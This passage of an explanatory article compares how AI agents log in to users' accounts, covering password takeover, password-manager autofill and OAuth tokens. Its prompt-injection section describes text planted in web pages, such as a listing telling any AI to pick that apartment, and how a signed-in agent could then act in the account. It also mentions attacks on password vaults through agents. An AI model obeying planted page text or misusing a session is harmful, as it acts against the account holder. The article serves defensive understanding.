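# How AI agents sign in to a user's accounts, and why users want to supervise the login

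## What signing in involves, and what changes when an agent does it

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses websites, apps or other software to carry out a task in several steps for a person. Many of the tasks people want to give an agent, such as paying a bill or moving an appointment, require logging in, so the agent needs access to the person's account. Companies have built several ways to provide this access, which differ in how much the person has to do and how much of the person's login credentials the agent holds.

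One ordinary task for an AI agent is checking whether a household is on the right electricity tariff. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a feature that gives ChatGPT its own web browser, includes this example: "Sign in to your utility account and compare plans."

### The login by hand

Suppose the account holder does the job herself. She opens the utility's website, which asks for a username and password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's standard on digital identity, defines a password as a secret that the user chooses and either memorises or writes down. Under the standard, the utility should store only a hash, which is the result of a one-way calculation on the password, and not a readable copy. At each login, it repeats the calculation on whatever the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

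Many services then ask for a second factor, an additional proof such as a code from a phone. Some send the code by text message. An authenticator app generates it on the phone instead. The phone and the service share a secret from when the user set up the app, and each computes the same short code from that secret and the current time. Passwords, codes and cryptographic keys are all credentials, meaning things that prove to a service who is signing in.

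The web's basic protocol doesn't link one request to the next, so the utility's server would have to ask for the password on every page unless it had another way to recognize the user. *Session management*, on Mozilla's developer reference site MDN, describes the usual solution. After a successful login, the server creates a record with a long random identifier and sends the identifier to the browser. The browser stores it in a small piece of data called a session cookie and attaches the cookie to every later request. The server looks up the identifier and shows the account.

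From then on, the site accepts the cookie in place of the password and second factor. The cookie works until she logs out or the session times out, either after a period of inactivity or after a fixed time even if she is still active. Some sites also require the password again before a risky step, such as changing the password.

### Why a stolen cookie can do a password's work

In the basic arrangement, the server checks whether the cookie is genuine but cannot reliably identify the sender, so a copy works as well as the original. Chen (2014) tested this on well-known sites in *Convenience over safety*, a student report from Princeton. One automated browser logged in and saved its cookies, then a second browser loaded them and requested a page that only the account's owner should be able to open. Chen's script logged in to 55 of the 109 sites in the study, and many sites required only the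 cookie from the second browser.

Attackers still steal cookies. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe malware that copies cookies from a victim's browser and sends them to attackers, who use or sell the access without learning a password. Once on the machine, the malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, and the engineers say no software-only defence reliably stops it.

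A cookie is weaker than a password in some respects, since it expires and the service can cancel it. But a thief who steals a cookie, unlike one who steals only a password, can skip the second-factor check because the user has already completed it.

Google's remedy ties the session to one device. Chrome keeps a private key in the computer's security chip, and the service issues only short-lived cookies. Chrome has to prove that it holds the key before it gets a new cookie, so a copied one soon stops working. Google announced in May, in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), that this protection is on by default in Chrome on Windows for users of Workspace, its business service, and is also available to personal Google accounts. Other websites have to add support themselves.

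The binding is meant to stop someone from stealing the cookie and using it on another machine. It does not restrain software already working inside the browser where the session is open. An agent works there, so it can use the cookie without reading it.

### Fake pages, password managers and passkeys

Phishing means luring people to an imitation of a site they use and collecting what they type there. MDN's *Phishing* gives the example of a real bank at my-bank.example.com and a fake one at my-bank.examp1e.com. A tired customer may well miss that the fake address has the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

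A password manager, a program that stores logins and enters them on request, is harder to fool in this way because it compares the page's address with the one saved alongside the password. By default, 1Password, one of the larger password managers, does not require an exact match. It offers a login anywhere on the same website and on some sites it recognises as belonging to the same organisation, so a login saved for appleid.apple.com also comes up on icloud.com. It would still offer no login on the imitation bank's site.

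When a password manager doesn't fill in a password, people who are used to tools failing may copy it out and paste it in by hand, which bypasses the protection. *Introducing stronger phishing protection in 1Password* (1P_Blake, 2026), a community manager's announcement, gives this habit as the reason for a new warning when a user pastes a password into a site that doesn't match the one saved with it.

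A fake login page can steal a one-time code as well as a password. It passes the password to the real site, and when that site requests a code, it asks the victim for the code and passes that on too. The attacker has to do this while the code is still valid, but ready-made phishing kits automate most of the work. NIST therefore counts neither passwords nor codes as phishing-resistant. It reserves that term for methods that protect the login "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in.

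Passkeys meet that standard. When the user registers, her device or password manager creates a pair of matching keys for that one site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. The browser looks only for passkeys made for the address it is visiting, so it finds none on the imitation site, even if the user believes the site is real.

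Before signing, the device normally requires a fingerprint, a face, a PIN or a touch. An agent cannot supply these, so on a site that accepts only passkeys, a person has to be present to log in. Most sites still accept other sign-in methods. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) found that 75% of 11,000 adults surveyed across ten countries, all regular users of online accounts, had turned on a passkey for at least some accounts, but that passwords were still widely used. The alliance promotes passkeys, so it had no motive to exaggerate how much people still use passwords. Like other logins, a passkey login generally ends with the service giving the browser a cookie or something similar.

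### The same errand with an agent

Now the account holder gives the job to an agent with a cloud browser, which runs on the agent company's computers and keeps its own cookies and logins. Being signed in on her laptop therefore doesn't sign the agent in.

In the version OpenAI currently offers paying users, the agent by default asks permission before it visits a new website. When it reaches the utility's login page, it stops. A separate model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the user can look at the address and a preview of the form. She types her username and password into that form and completes the second factor. OpenAI says that the username and password go straight to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them and that the company does not store them. The agent then reads the current plan in the signed-in account and compares it with the others. It is designed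 to ask again before any commitment that is hard to undo, which presumably includes switching tariff.

In an older method called takeover, still used as a fallback, the agent pauses and the user operates the browser herself, then hands it back. ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, handled logins this way.

The form and the takeover are both meant to keep the password out of what the model reads. Copes (2026), in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, explains that text a model has read can reappear in a reply, a log or a form on another site, and has already gone to the model's provider as part of the conversation. Secrets can also leak in places that don't involve the model.

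| Place | What can get out there | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | A password or code typed as a message | Use the login form or a takeover instead |
| Screenshots sent to the model | A password left visible in a field; after login, bills and personal details | Take over while entering secrets; delete the chat afterwards |
| The web page | Anything entered on an imitation site | Check the address before typing or approving |
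| Stored cookies | The signed-in session | Log out; clear the site's data from the cloud browser |
| Logs | Passwords, cookies or account details that software wrote down along the way | Change the password and end open sessions if a log leaks |

Some agents depend on screenshots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a system that used screenshots of its browser window to work out where to click. It took none while the user was in control, which protected the password. Screenshots from the rest of the task stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and could remain on OpenAI's systems for up to 90 days after that. For the utility errand, those screenshots might include a home address and a year of bills.

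The user can also step in between these points. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design of Chrome's own agent, which records each step in a work log that the user can follow. She can pause the agent, take over or stop it at any time. The agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager, buys anything or sends a message.

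All of this assumes that somebody is watching, but an active session is no longer evidence of that. NIST's *Session Management* calls for services to time out inactive sessions and periodically ask for the login again, to confirm that the user is still present. Activity resets the inactivity timer, so an agent that keeps clicking keeps the session from timing out for inactivity. OpenAI tells users that a cloud browser task can continue after they have turned off their phone. The fixed time limit for logging in again still applies, but it may be long.

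### Instructions planted in a page

An agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that a person at the keyboard does not have in the same form. Prompt injection is text planted in a page, message or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example in which a user asks an agent to find apartments that fit certain criteria, and a landlord has hidden an instruction in one listing for any AI to pick that apartment regardless of the criteria. If the trick works, the user gets a poor recommendation.

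The cause is the way language models process text. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a model receives the user's request and the page's content as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from material to read. Developers train models to favour the user's instructions, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness completely and advises designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

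An agent that follows an instruction planted on a tariff comparison site can give the user bad advice, and if it is signed in to the user's account, it can also read the account and take actions in it. It is therefore worth checking whether the task needs a login. If the utility publishes its tariffs, the agent could compare them without signing in, using the household's yearly consumption copied from a bill.

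### Three questions that get confused

Who sees the password, who holds the signed-in session, and who decides what to do with it are separate questions, though arguments about agents and logins often conflate them. If the account holder pastes her password into the chat and leaves the agent to it, the agent's side sees the password, holds the session, and decides how to use it. If the agent works in her own browser, where she is already signed in, nobody types a password and the session cookie stays on her computer, but the agent may still choose every click.

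In OpenAI's cloud browser, the model does not see the password, and the session is kept on the company's machines. Control is shared, with the agent taking routine steps and the user supposed to have some control over serious ones. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, wrote that the password was not the problem. The cookie left in the cloud browser is enough to enter the account without a password or second factor. Even if the AI never sees the password, users still need to know where the session is kept and who controls what happens in it.

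There are four main views on how an agent should log in. The first is that the user should enter the password herself whenever the agent reaches a login page. The second is that a password manager should fill it in once she approves, without showing it to the agent. The third is that agents should not use human passwords at all, but should have their own tokens or keys that allow only certain actions. The fourth is that the service should decide, because it has its own reasons to admit agents, restrict them or turn them away.

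## The view that the user should enter the password

The main argument for having the user type the password is that an agent has no use for it after login. To compare tariffs, for example, an agent only needs access to the utility account. A model that has never read a password cannot repeat it in a reply or enter it on the wrong site. OpenAI designed the login for ChatGPT agent on this reasoning. It wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), that the model doesn't need the password, "and it's safer if it never sees it."

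Entering the password herself also lets the user look at the site before she trusts it. An agent may follow a stranger's link to a fake login page. If the user has to enter the password, the stranger must fool her as well as the agent. This helps only if she reads the address, but she may also know things the agent doesn't, such as which company supplies her electricity.

If the user enters the password herself, the utility doesn't have to build anything for agents, and she doesn't need a password manager. If the account has a second factor, she probably has to be there anyway, because the code is sent to her phone. She can also refuse when the agent asks her to log in, for example because she realises that the published tariffs would be enough.

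### Takeover in Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator, one of OpenAI's first agents, had users take over the browser to log in. OpenAI released it in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It had its own browser, viewed pages through screenshots, and clicked and typed to use them. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The user could also take over at any other time, but Operator would ask only if the model detected that it had reached one of these steps.

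ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, still had users enter their own passwords. The user chose "Take over browser" from a menu and typed her login details while screenshots were off. OpenAI said it neither collected nor stored those details. Once she handed the browser back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. OpenAI warned that this could fail, and that the agent might then have to re-establish the run or ask her again.

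The cookies from the login stayed in the agent's browser for as long as each website allowed, so the agent might not need a password on a second visit to the utility's website. One click in the settings deleted all browsing data and logged the agent out everywhere.

ChatGPT agent could read a user's email or calendar through connectors, which are direct links to other apps. But the user had to take over the browser and log in before the agent could take actions on those sites.

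Takeover does not prevent mistakes the agent makes after the login. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the safety work before the release, describes a test of the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Five of them were hard to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Hiding a password would not have prevented any of these five. OpenAI estimates from its own tests that asking the user to confirm important actions cut the risk by about 90%.

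OpenAI also added watch mode, which paused the agent on certain sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the page. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode in ChatGPT agent turned on when the agent was working in a logged-in account, such as email or banking, and stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent saved the user less effort on those accounts because she had to watch it. OpenAI trained both products to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers, regardless of how the user had logged in.

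### The sign-in form in ChatGPT's cloud browser

OpenAI has since withdrawn both products and directs users to ChatGPT Work, its current service for longer tasks, which includes the cloud browser. When that browser launched in July 2026, it did not allow logins. OpenAI told users that it worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials and could not use autofill or a password manager. It could save cookies but not use them to sign in. It could, for example, track a parcel by combining details from a connected email account with a public tracking page, but it would have had to stop the utility errand at the login page.

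OpenAI was less strict about the browser inside its desktop app, where the user and ChatGPT look at the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT could wait while the user signed in.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 25 August the company lifted the restriction on the cloud browser for Plus and Pro subscribers. The same change introduced the sign-in form that the account holder uses on the utility errand. By default, the agent asks her for permission to open the utility's website. She can instead have ChatGPT check each address and ask only when one seems unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against.

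At the login page, the review model checks the sign-in request and where the user's details would go before she sees the request. She can then inspect the live website, the address and the preview. After the login, the session stays in the cloud browser for later tasks until it expires or she clears it in the settings, for that site or for all sites.

The review model should make the form safer than a takeover without a review. If a planted instruction has led the agent to a fake login page, a second model and then the user can still catch it. But OpenAI gives no figure on its help page for how many fake pages the model catches, and the user can type her password without checking the address.

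OpenAI's promise to keep the password away from the model and out of its training data is the company's own claim about its software. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* covered the launch and repeated OpenAI's account of how it handles passwords without testing it. The promise also doesn't mean that the password stays off OpenAI's systems. The remote browser runs on OpenAI's side, so the password passes through a machine outside the user's control on its way to the utility. The user is relying on OpenAI to keep it away from the model there and to discard it afterwards.

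MacStories tested the login a day after the launch, with mixed results. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. At other times the cloud browser prompted the reviewer to take over manually, but the controls had frozen or the login panel didn't appear.

The login worked better on an iPhone. On a website with a simple username and password, the form appeared, the login succeeded and the agent found what the reviewer had asked for. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links showed a CAPTCHA, so the reviewer had to take over and solve several challenges. MacStories liked what the agent could do after login but found getting past the login "still too frustrating". This was one person's first day with the feature, and OpenAI may have fixed many of these problems since.

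### Where other products put the handover

Google's agent, Gemini in Chrome, works in the user's own browser and leaves different steps to her. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to take over for steps such as finalising a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. For others, such as submitting a form or changing the user's data, it aims to ask only for confirmation. Signing in is on neither list, because Google's password manager can do it with the user's permission.

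On the utility errand, Gemini might therefore sign in and compare plans without the account holder typing anything. If the best tariff came from another supplier, Gemini would be expected to hand control to her when she needed to open an account and accept that supplier's terms. This involves her at the steps that bind her, which makes some sense because reading a tariff in her own account commits her to nothing.

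Google warns that Gemini may make mistakes, such as buying something without permission or asking the user to take over a step that it could normally do itself. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes.

Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, let the user choose between two modes before a task began, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. In logged-in mode, the agent could use the sites where she was already signed in, so often no one had to type a password. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, the agent paused to make sure she was watching.

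In logged-out mode, the agent did not use the account holder's existing cookies and entered an account only with her specific approval. She could have started the utility errand logged out and approved only the utility account, which would have kept the agent out of her email and bank. For a task that needs a single account, this looks like the better choice, even though she has to log in.

OpenAI has also discontinued Atlas. Its announcement, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, gave 9 August 2026 as the shutdown date and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. These still offer a similar choice. The desktop app's browser keeps its own cookies and starts without the user's Chrome logins, while the extension uses the sessions already open in Chrome.

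Manus, a general-purpose agent with its own cloud browser, has the user take over to log in to a site by hand, and tries to make this necessary only once. After she logs in, Manus asks whether it should save the login so that it can return without her help. If she agrees, it encrypts the site's cookies and local storage (other data the site keeps in the browser) and uploads them to its servers. For a later task, it loads them into a fresh browser, which the site treats as already signed in. According to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser*, this also works when she moves to another device.

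Manus says that it does not store passwords and that it encrypts the login data before uploading it and again in storage. These are the company's own claims, and the cookies it does store can be used in place of the password.

Manus has a button that deletes all saved logins, though the company warns that sessions already open may stay signed in. The company also tells users to be careful about sharing links to the agent's workspace, since a link may include a live login.

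### The cost to unattended work

A login that needs the user defeats part of the purpose of an agent. In its announcement of the August change, OpenAI invites people to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". If the utility's website asks for a password ten minutes after the account holder has gone to bed, the tariff comparison waits until morning. The problem is worse for recurring tasks, because ChatGPT agent could repeat a job every day, week or month, and any of those runs could stall at a login page with nobody there to sign in.

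Supporters of user-entered passwords can reply that a saved session makes the interruption rare, because the user signs in once and the agent's next task starts inside the account. Manus' *What is Cloud Browser?* recommends logging in to frequently used accounts before giving the agent any tasks, so that the login happens while the user is already at the keyboard. A MacStories review offers some evidence that saved sessions work. After logging in to two sites on an iPhone, the reviewer stayed signed in to them in the cloud browser and could use both from the Mac, where logging in had failed.

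How often the user must log in again depends largely on the website, which decides when a session ends. Manus acknowledges that its cloud browser may face more login challenges than a home computer, because it connects from a data centre and some services flag that traffic as automated. For banks and other sensitive accounts, Manus suggests an alternative that works in the user's own browser, with her home connection and existing logins.

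How often a user has to log in also depends on how the product stores sessions. Grok Bot is a product with several agents that each have a browser. In the bug report *Grok Bot*, manolito_nora describes signing in to a site for one agent and then having to repeat the whole login when a second agent opened the same site. The user had expected one login per account to serve all the agents. This is a single complaint, but if the product works as described, a person with ten agents could have to log in to the same account ten times.

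With this reply, part of the original case also no longer holds, namely that the user would look at the site before the agent got in. With a saved session, later tasks never reach a login page, so she doesn't get that chance, although the product may still ask her to confirm a payment or another serious step. Once the agent is signed in, a planted instruction can also do harm without the password.

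Saving the session doesn't make the password any less safe, but it gives the user less control over when the agent uses the account. If the agent only compares tariffs once a year, she can easily clear the session afterwards and type the password again next time. That would be unworkable for an agent that has to check an account every morning.

OpenAI's newest agents can sign in without the user typing her password. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Since 2 December, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot can sign in with a login the user has saved, once she approves, and then stay signed in until the session expires.

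## The view that a password manager should fill it in once the user approves

People who use a password manager already keep logins like the utility's in it and are used to letting it fill in the form. Supporters of autofill with approval want agents to use those saved logins too. The agent asks for a login, the user approves the request, and the password manager enters the password on the page without showing it to the agent. The user can approve with a fingerprint instead of typing a long password and a code from a phone, which can take a minute.

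Cohen and Culea (2026) say in *1Password for Claude*, the launch post for one of these products, that a user whose agent reaches a login page has had to choose between handing over the password and doing the task herself. That overstates the problem, because in a takeover she does only the login and then hands the task back to the agent. Wang, also writing for 1Password, makes a better argument in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. When an agent stops to wait for a password, people often give it the password to keep the task moving, and copies can then end up in prompts and logs. If Wang is right, an easier login could be safer in practice because people would be less tempted to do this. But Wang gives no figures for how often they do, and 1Password sells a product that makes the login easier.

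Autofill also protects against fake login pages better than typing does. In a takeover, the user has to notice a wrong address herself. A password manager should refuse to fill in a fake page even if the page has fooled the agent and the user has approved the request without looking.

### How Claude signs in with 1Password

1Password for Claude, released on 16 July 2026, connects the password manager 1Password to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the feature is in beta for people with a paid Claude plan. It works only on a Mac and needs both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions.

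The account holder first connects the 1Password and Claude desktop apps. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to make sure it comes from Anthropic, then asks her to confirm the connection with her fingerprint or her 1Password account password. She doesn't have to repeat this for every task.

She then asks Claude to sign in to the utility account and compare plans. When Claude reaches the login page, it asks 1Password for that site's login and can attach a short reason. 1Password says on its security page that its software treats everything in the request as unproven. The software uses the request only to look for matching logins, and it displays the text plainly so that an attacker can't make it look like one of 1Password's own messages. The reason could still be false, since the agent wrote it.

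A prompt from the 1Password app shows her which login Claude has requested. If she has two accounts with the utility, she can switch to the other one. She can also add more logins or refuse. If she approves the request with her fingerprint, the desktop app sends the chosen login, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension on the same Mac.

Claude now stops reading the page. If the page matches a website saved with the login, the extension fills in the username, the password and any one-time code it can generate. It then submits the form, checks that the submission went through, and clears the fields if it didn't. Claude starts reading the page again only after this, when the password should be gone. 1Password reports to Claude whether the login succeeded, but doesn't share the details it filled in.

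This depends on Claude pausing, and 1Password presumably has to rely on Anthropic's extension for that, because the extension is the software that reads the page. 1Password acknowledges a related risk on its security page. After the apps are connected, 1Password trusts the Claude app to identify its own sessions correctly. An attacker who took over the app could request logins, though the user would still have to approve each one.

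The pause hides the password from the model, but the website still receives it, as in any login, and scripts on the page can read it. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper on a safer way to send passwords through browsers, warns that these scripts and other browser extensions can steal a password that a manager has filled in.

### What Claude can see, and for how long

For each login the user approves, Claude can see the title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it. It cannot see the password or the rest of the vault, the password manager's encrypted store. Once signed in, it can also read anything in the utility account, including the address and the bills.

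An agent that controls a browser might click the password manager's buttons, as a person would. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on a 1Password vault through Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. 1Password guards against such clicks with Agentic Mode. When an agent takes control of a tab, the 1Password extension removes its notifications, login suggestions and save-password prompts from the page. The agent can then get a login only by asking for it. Agentic Mode is on by default, even for people who haven't connected Claude to 1Password, and it also works with some other agents.

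Agentic Mode may also lock the user out of the extension. According to 1Password's setup guide, users can't sign in to other websites with the extension while the mode is on, and have to close Claude's tab group to get it back. On its security page, the company describes a narrower lock that applies only to the tab the agent controls. If the setup guide is right, a user can't log in to her bank with the extension while Claude is comparing tariffs.

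Agentic Mode covers the browser extension, but users can also open their vault as an ordinary web page. In an advisory on AI browsers, 1Password describes a separate setting that turns off automatic sign-in on that page, and suggests setting the extension to lock sooner.

Claude loses access to an approved login when it reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. A new session needs a new approval. Within a session, one approval can cover several logins. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can work across several sites in one task without a prompt at each step. The user can check the vault's usage history to see what she released.

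The nine-hour limit applies to the copy of the login held by the extension. *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?*, by an independent developer at travis.media, points out that the limit doesn't end the session on the utility's website. Unless the account holder logs out or the site ends the session, Claude could presumably return to the account in the same browser without using 1Password again.

### From developers' tools to personal agents

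1Password first offered this kind of login in October 2025 as Secure Agentic Autofill. It worked with Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for developers building agents. SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025) describes it as part of 1Password's product for businesses. This first version already had the main steps: the agent reported that it needed a login, a person approved, and the 1Password extension filled in the form.

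The extension ran in a remote browser, so 1Password built an encrypted channel to it from the device where the user approved the request. The channel keeps anyone in between from reading the password. But the extension has to decrypt the password to fill in the form, and it does this on a machine the user doesn't control. OpenAI's sign-in form has the same weakness. The later integration with Claude avoids it because the browser is on the user's own Mac. 1Password says that no passwords pass through its own servers or Anthropic's.

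In October 2026, 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the method to more of the agents that people use at home (1Password, 2026). Each agent identifies itself with its own digital key, and the user approves the request on her device. The company explains in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) that 1Password removes the password from the page after the website accepts the login.

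The new platform launched with two agents, Meta's Muse and SpaceX's Grok Bot. *1Password launches solution for safely using logins with AI agents* (Hall, 2026) reported that integrations with OpenAI and Anthropic would follow and that 1Password had opened a waitlist. The press release is easy to misread because it describes ChatGPT Work and dots as if they already worked with 1Password. It quotes Anthropic's product chief as saying that 1Password will "soon" complete sign-ins for Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works inside the tools teams use.

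At the October launch, an individual user could connect 1Password to Claude on a Mac through the July integration, and to Muse or Grok Bot once the rollout reached her. 1Password includes the new platform in its individual and family plans.

1Password requires Claude's users to approve again for every new session, but for the wider platform it says only that how often it asks may vary by integration. This could matter to people with many Grok Bot agents, such as the user who complained about repeating a login for a second one. The vault would save them the typing, but they might still have to approve each agent separately.

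### Google's version in Chrome

Google makes the browser, the agent and the password manager, so it can handle the login without a partner. When Gemini reaches the utility's login page, it prompts the user for permission before Chrome signs in with Google Password Manager. Parker says the model has no direct access to stored passwords, but doesn't describe step by step how Chrome keeps them from Gemini while filling in the form.

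The user's permission can outlast the task. Google lists the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically under "Gemini can sign in for you" in the password manager's settings. She can withdraw permission by deleting a site from the list. If she leaves her utility account on the list, Gemini could presumably sign in next year without asking, while Claude would need her to approve again.

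Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site. It checks the address against a fixed list, so this confirmation doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Purchases and messages are harder to catch because they can happen on any site and take many forms. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before them, and that Google is still working on cases its checks miss.

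Google can also restrict what the agent does after the login, which a separate password manager can't do. A second model, called the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action that Gemini proposes and blocks it if it doesn't serve the user's request. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't influence it directly by planting text on the page.

Chrome also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version had only the second list. If someone planted an instruction on a tariff comparison site for Gemini to open the account holder's email, this restriction should stop Gemini from doing so, even though she is signed in to it in the same browser.

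Phi, a Mac browser, connects agents to Bitwarden, an open-source password manager. According to *Agent Password Manager*, by Phi's developer, Phinomenon, the user can approve an agent's request once, for ten minutes or permanently. She can extend the two longer approvals to all her agents. Phi also has a switch that lets any agent use any saved login without asking, but Phinomenon advises most people to leave it off.

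| Product | How long an approval can last | How the user can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Until the task ends, or nine hours at most | Close the browser |
| Gemini with Google Password Manager | Until the user withdraws it | Delete the site in the password manager's settings |
| Phi with Bitwarden | One request, ten minutes or indefinitely | Revoke the approval in Phi's settings |

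### Logins that still need the user

1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys. The account holder can use it only if the utility also accepts a password, so she may have to keep a password she doesn't otherwise need. A thief can still phish that password, so she loses some of the benefit of the passkey. Buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work either. The product can fill in the codes that an authenticator app would generate, but if the utility sends its code by text message, she still has to enter it herself.

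Approving a login is quicker than typing the password, but the user has to be there for both, so an overnight task can stall at the login page just as it would with a takeover. Phi treats a request as refused if nobody answers it within 60 seconds. With Claude, the user could start the task in the evening, approve the login and let Claude use it for up to nine hours, but only if Claude reaches the login page while the user is still awake.

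A permanent approval solves this problem because the agent can sign in while the user is asleep, but then nobody reviews the request. Google advises users to be especially watchful when Gemini is signed in to sites with financial, legal or medical information, which is hard to do overnight. If users are asked every time, however, they may see so many prompts that they start approving them without reading.

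Permanent approval therefore suits frequent tasks better than rare ones such as a yearly tariff comparison, and it should be limited to accounts that contain nothing an attacker could use to do much harm.

### Keeping every login in one vault

*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* notes that a password manager can also become a single point of failure. Someone who gets into the vault may get into every account whose login it holds. 1Password says its protections for Claude cannot stop an attacker who already has administrator access to the user's Mac or can run software on it under the user's account.

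The risk is greater if the vault also generates the one-time codes. A code is meant to be additional proof, but 1Password can fill in both the password and the code after one approval. Phinomenon doesn't allow this. Phi never releases two-factor codes to agents, because that would put both factors behind a single prompt. The user has to type the code herself.

1Password's choice saves effort and may be good enough for a utility account. For her main email account, the user could keep the codes in a separate app on her phone. The agent would then have to stop for the code, but someone who broke into the vault would not have everything needed to log in.

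Attackers can also target the password manager's buttons on a web page through clickjacking, in which a malicious page misleads a person about what she is clicking. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that several password managers' browser extensions were exposed to this attack.

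1Password had already submitted an update to the browser stores in August 2025. The company says there is no comprehensive technical fix and it is focusing on giving users more control and warning them when it fills something in. It also says it fills in a login only on the websites saved with that login, so an attacker would first have to compromise one of those sites. Agentic Mode should help in the agent's tab because it removes the buttons that such an attack uses.

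A user can accidentally defeat the check on the website's address. If 1Password doesn't suggest the right login for Claude, the company advises users to compare the address saved in the vault with the login page's address and update the saved one if they differ. This is reasonable advice when a utility has moved its login page. But if an agent has landed on an imitation site, a user who follows the advice without looking closely adds the fake address to her vault, and 1Password will then fill in her password there.

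### Who has tested these claims

Most public information about these designs comes from companies with a commercial interest in them. 1Password earns money from subscriptions, and Anthropic and Google want people to trust their agents with more tasks. News coverage has added little. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, for example, bases its account of the design on 1Password's blog post. The developer at travis.media concludes that the handover is "genuinely well designed", but based this on an analysis of how the product is supposed to work and did not try to attack it.

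1Password has outside firms examine its products and publishes many of their reports, but no outside audit of its agent integrations appears to be public. Google tests Chrome's agent by generating malicious websites designed to mislead it, and pays outsiders up to $20,000 for showing how to break the agent's security boundaries. Parker doesn't say how often the attacks in Google's own tests succeed.

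An independent tester could check 1Password's main claim by recording everything Claude's software sends to Anthropic during a login and searching the recording for the password. Failed logins would deserve the most attention, because the password may still be on the page when the attempt ends. The developer at travis.media worries more about what Claude might do once signed in, and recommends starting with accounts where a mistake would do little damage. A utility account is probably a better first choice than a bank or main email account.

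## The view that agents should use limited tokens or keys of their own

The agent ends up in the same signed-in account whether the account holder types her password or 1Password fills it in. An agent she asked to compare her utility's tariffs may also be able to switch her plan. The utility's server receives the same kind of session cookie from the agent as from her, so it cannot reliably tell their clicks apart.

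Supporters of limited access want the utility to issue the agent a separate credential that covers only the task, rather than have the agent sign in as the user. If the agent then follows a planted instruction to switch the plan, the utility's server rejects the request.

The argument for limited tokens is older than AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving passwords to other apps. The apps have to store the passwords, typically in readable form, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. The user can't limit an app to some of her data or to a few days. To shut out one app, she has to change her password, which shuts out all the others too.

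South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add that a service can't adjust for an agent's weaknesses without information about them. In their hypothetical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal, which treats the agent as if it could do whatever a doctor can. The portal gives the agent a video assessment it can't process, and the agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have sent the video to a person for review.

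### How OAuth gives an app limited access

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program access to part of an account without sharing the password. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The site issues the printing service an access token, a string that lets it do certain things in the account for a limited time. The token's scope is the list of actions and data it covers.

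If the utility supports OAuth, the tariff errand could go like this:

1. The agent's software opens the utility's authorization page in the account holder's browser. The link identifies the software and lists the scopes it wants.
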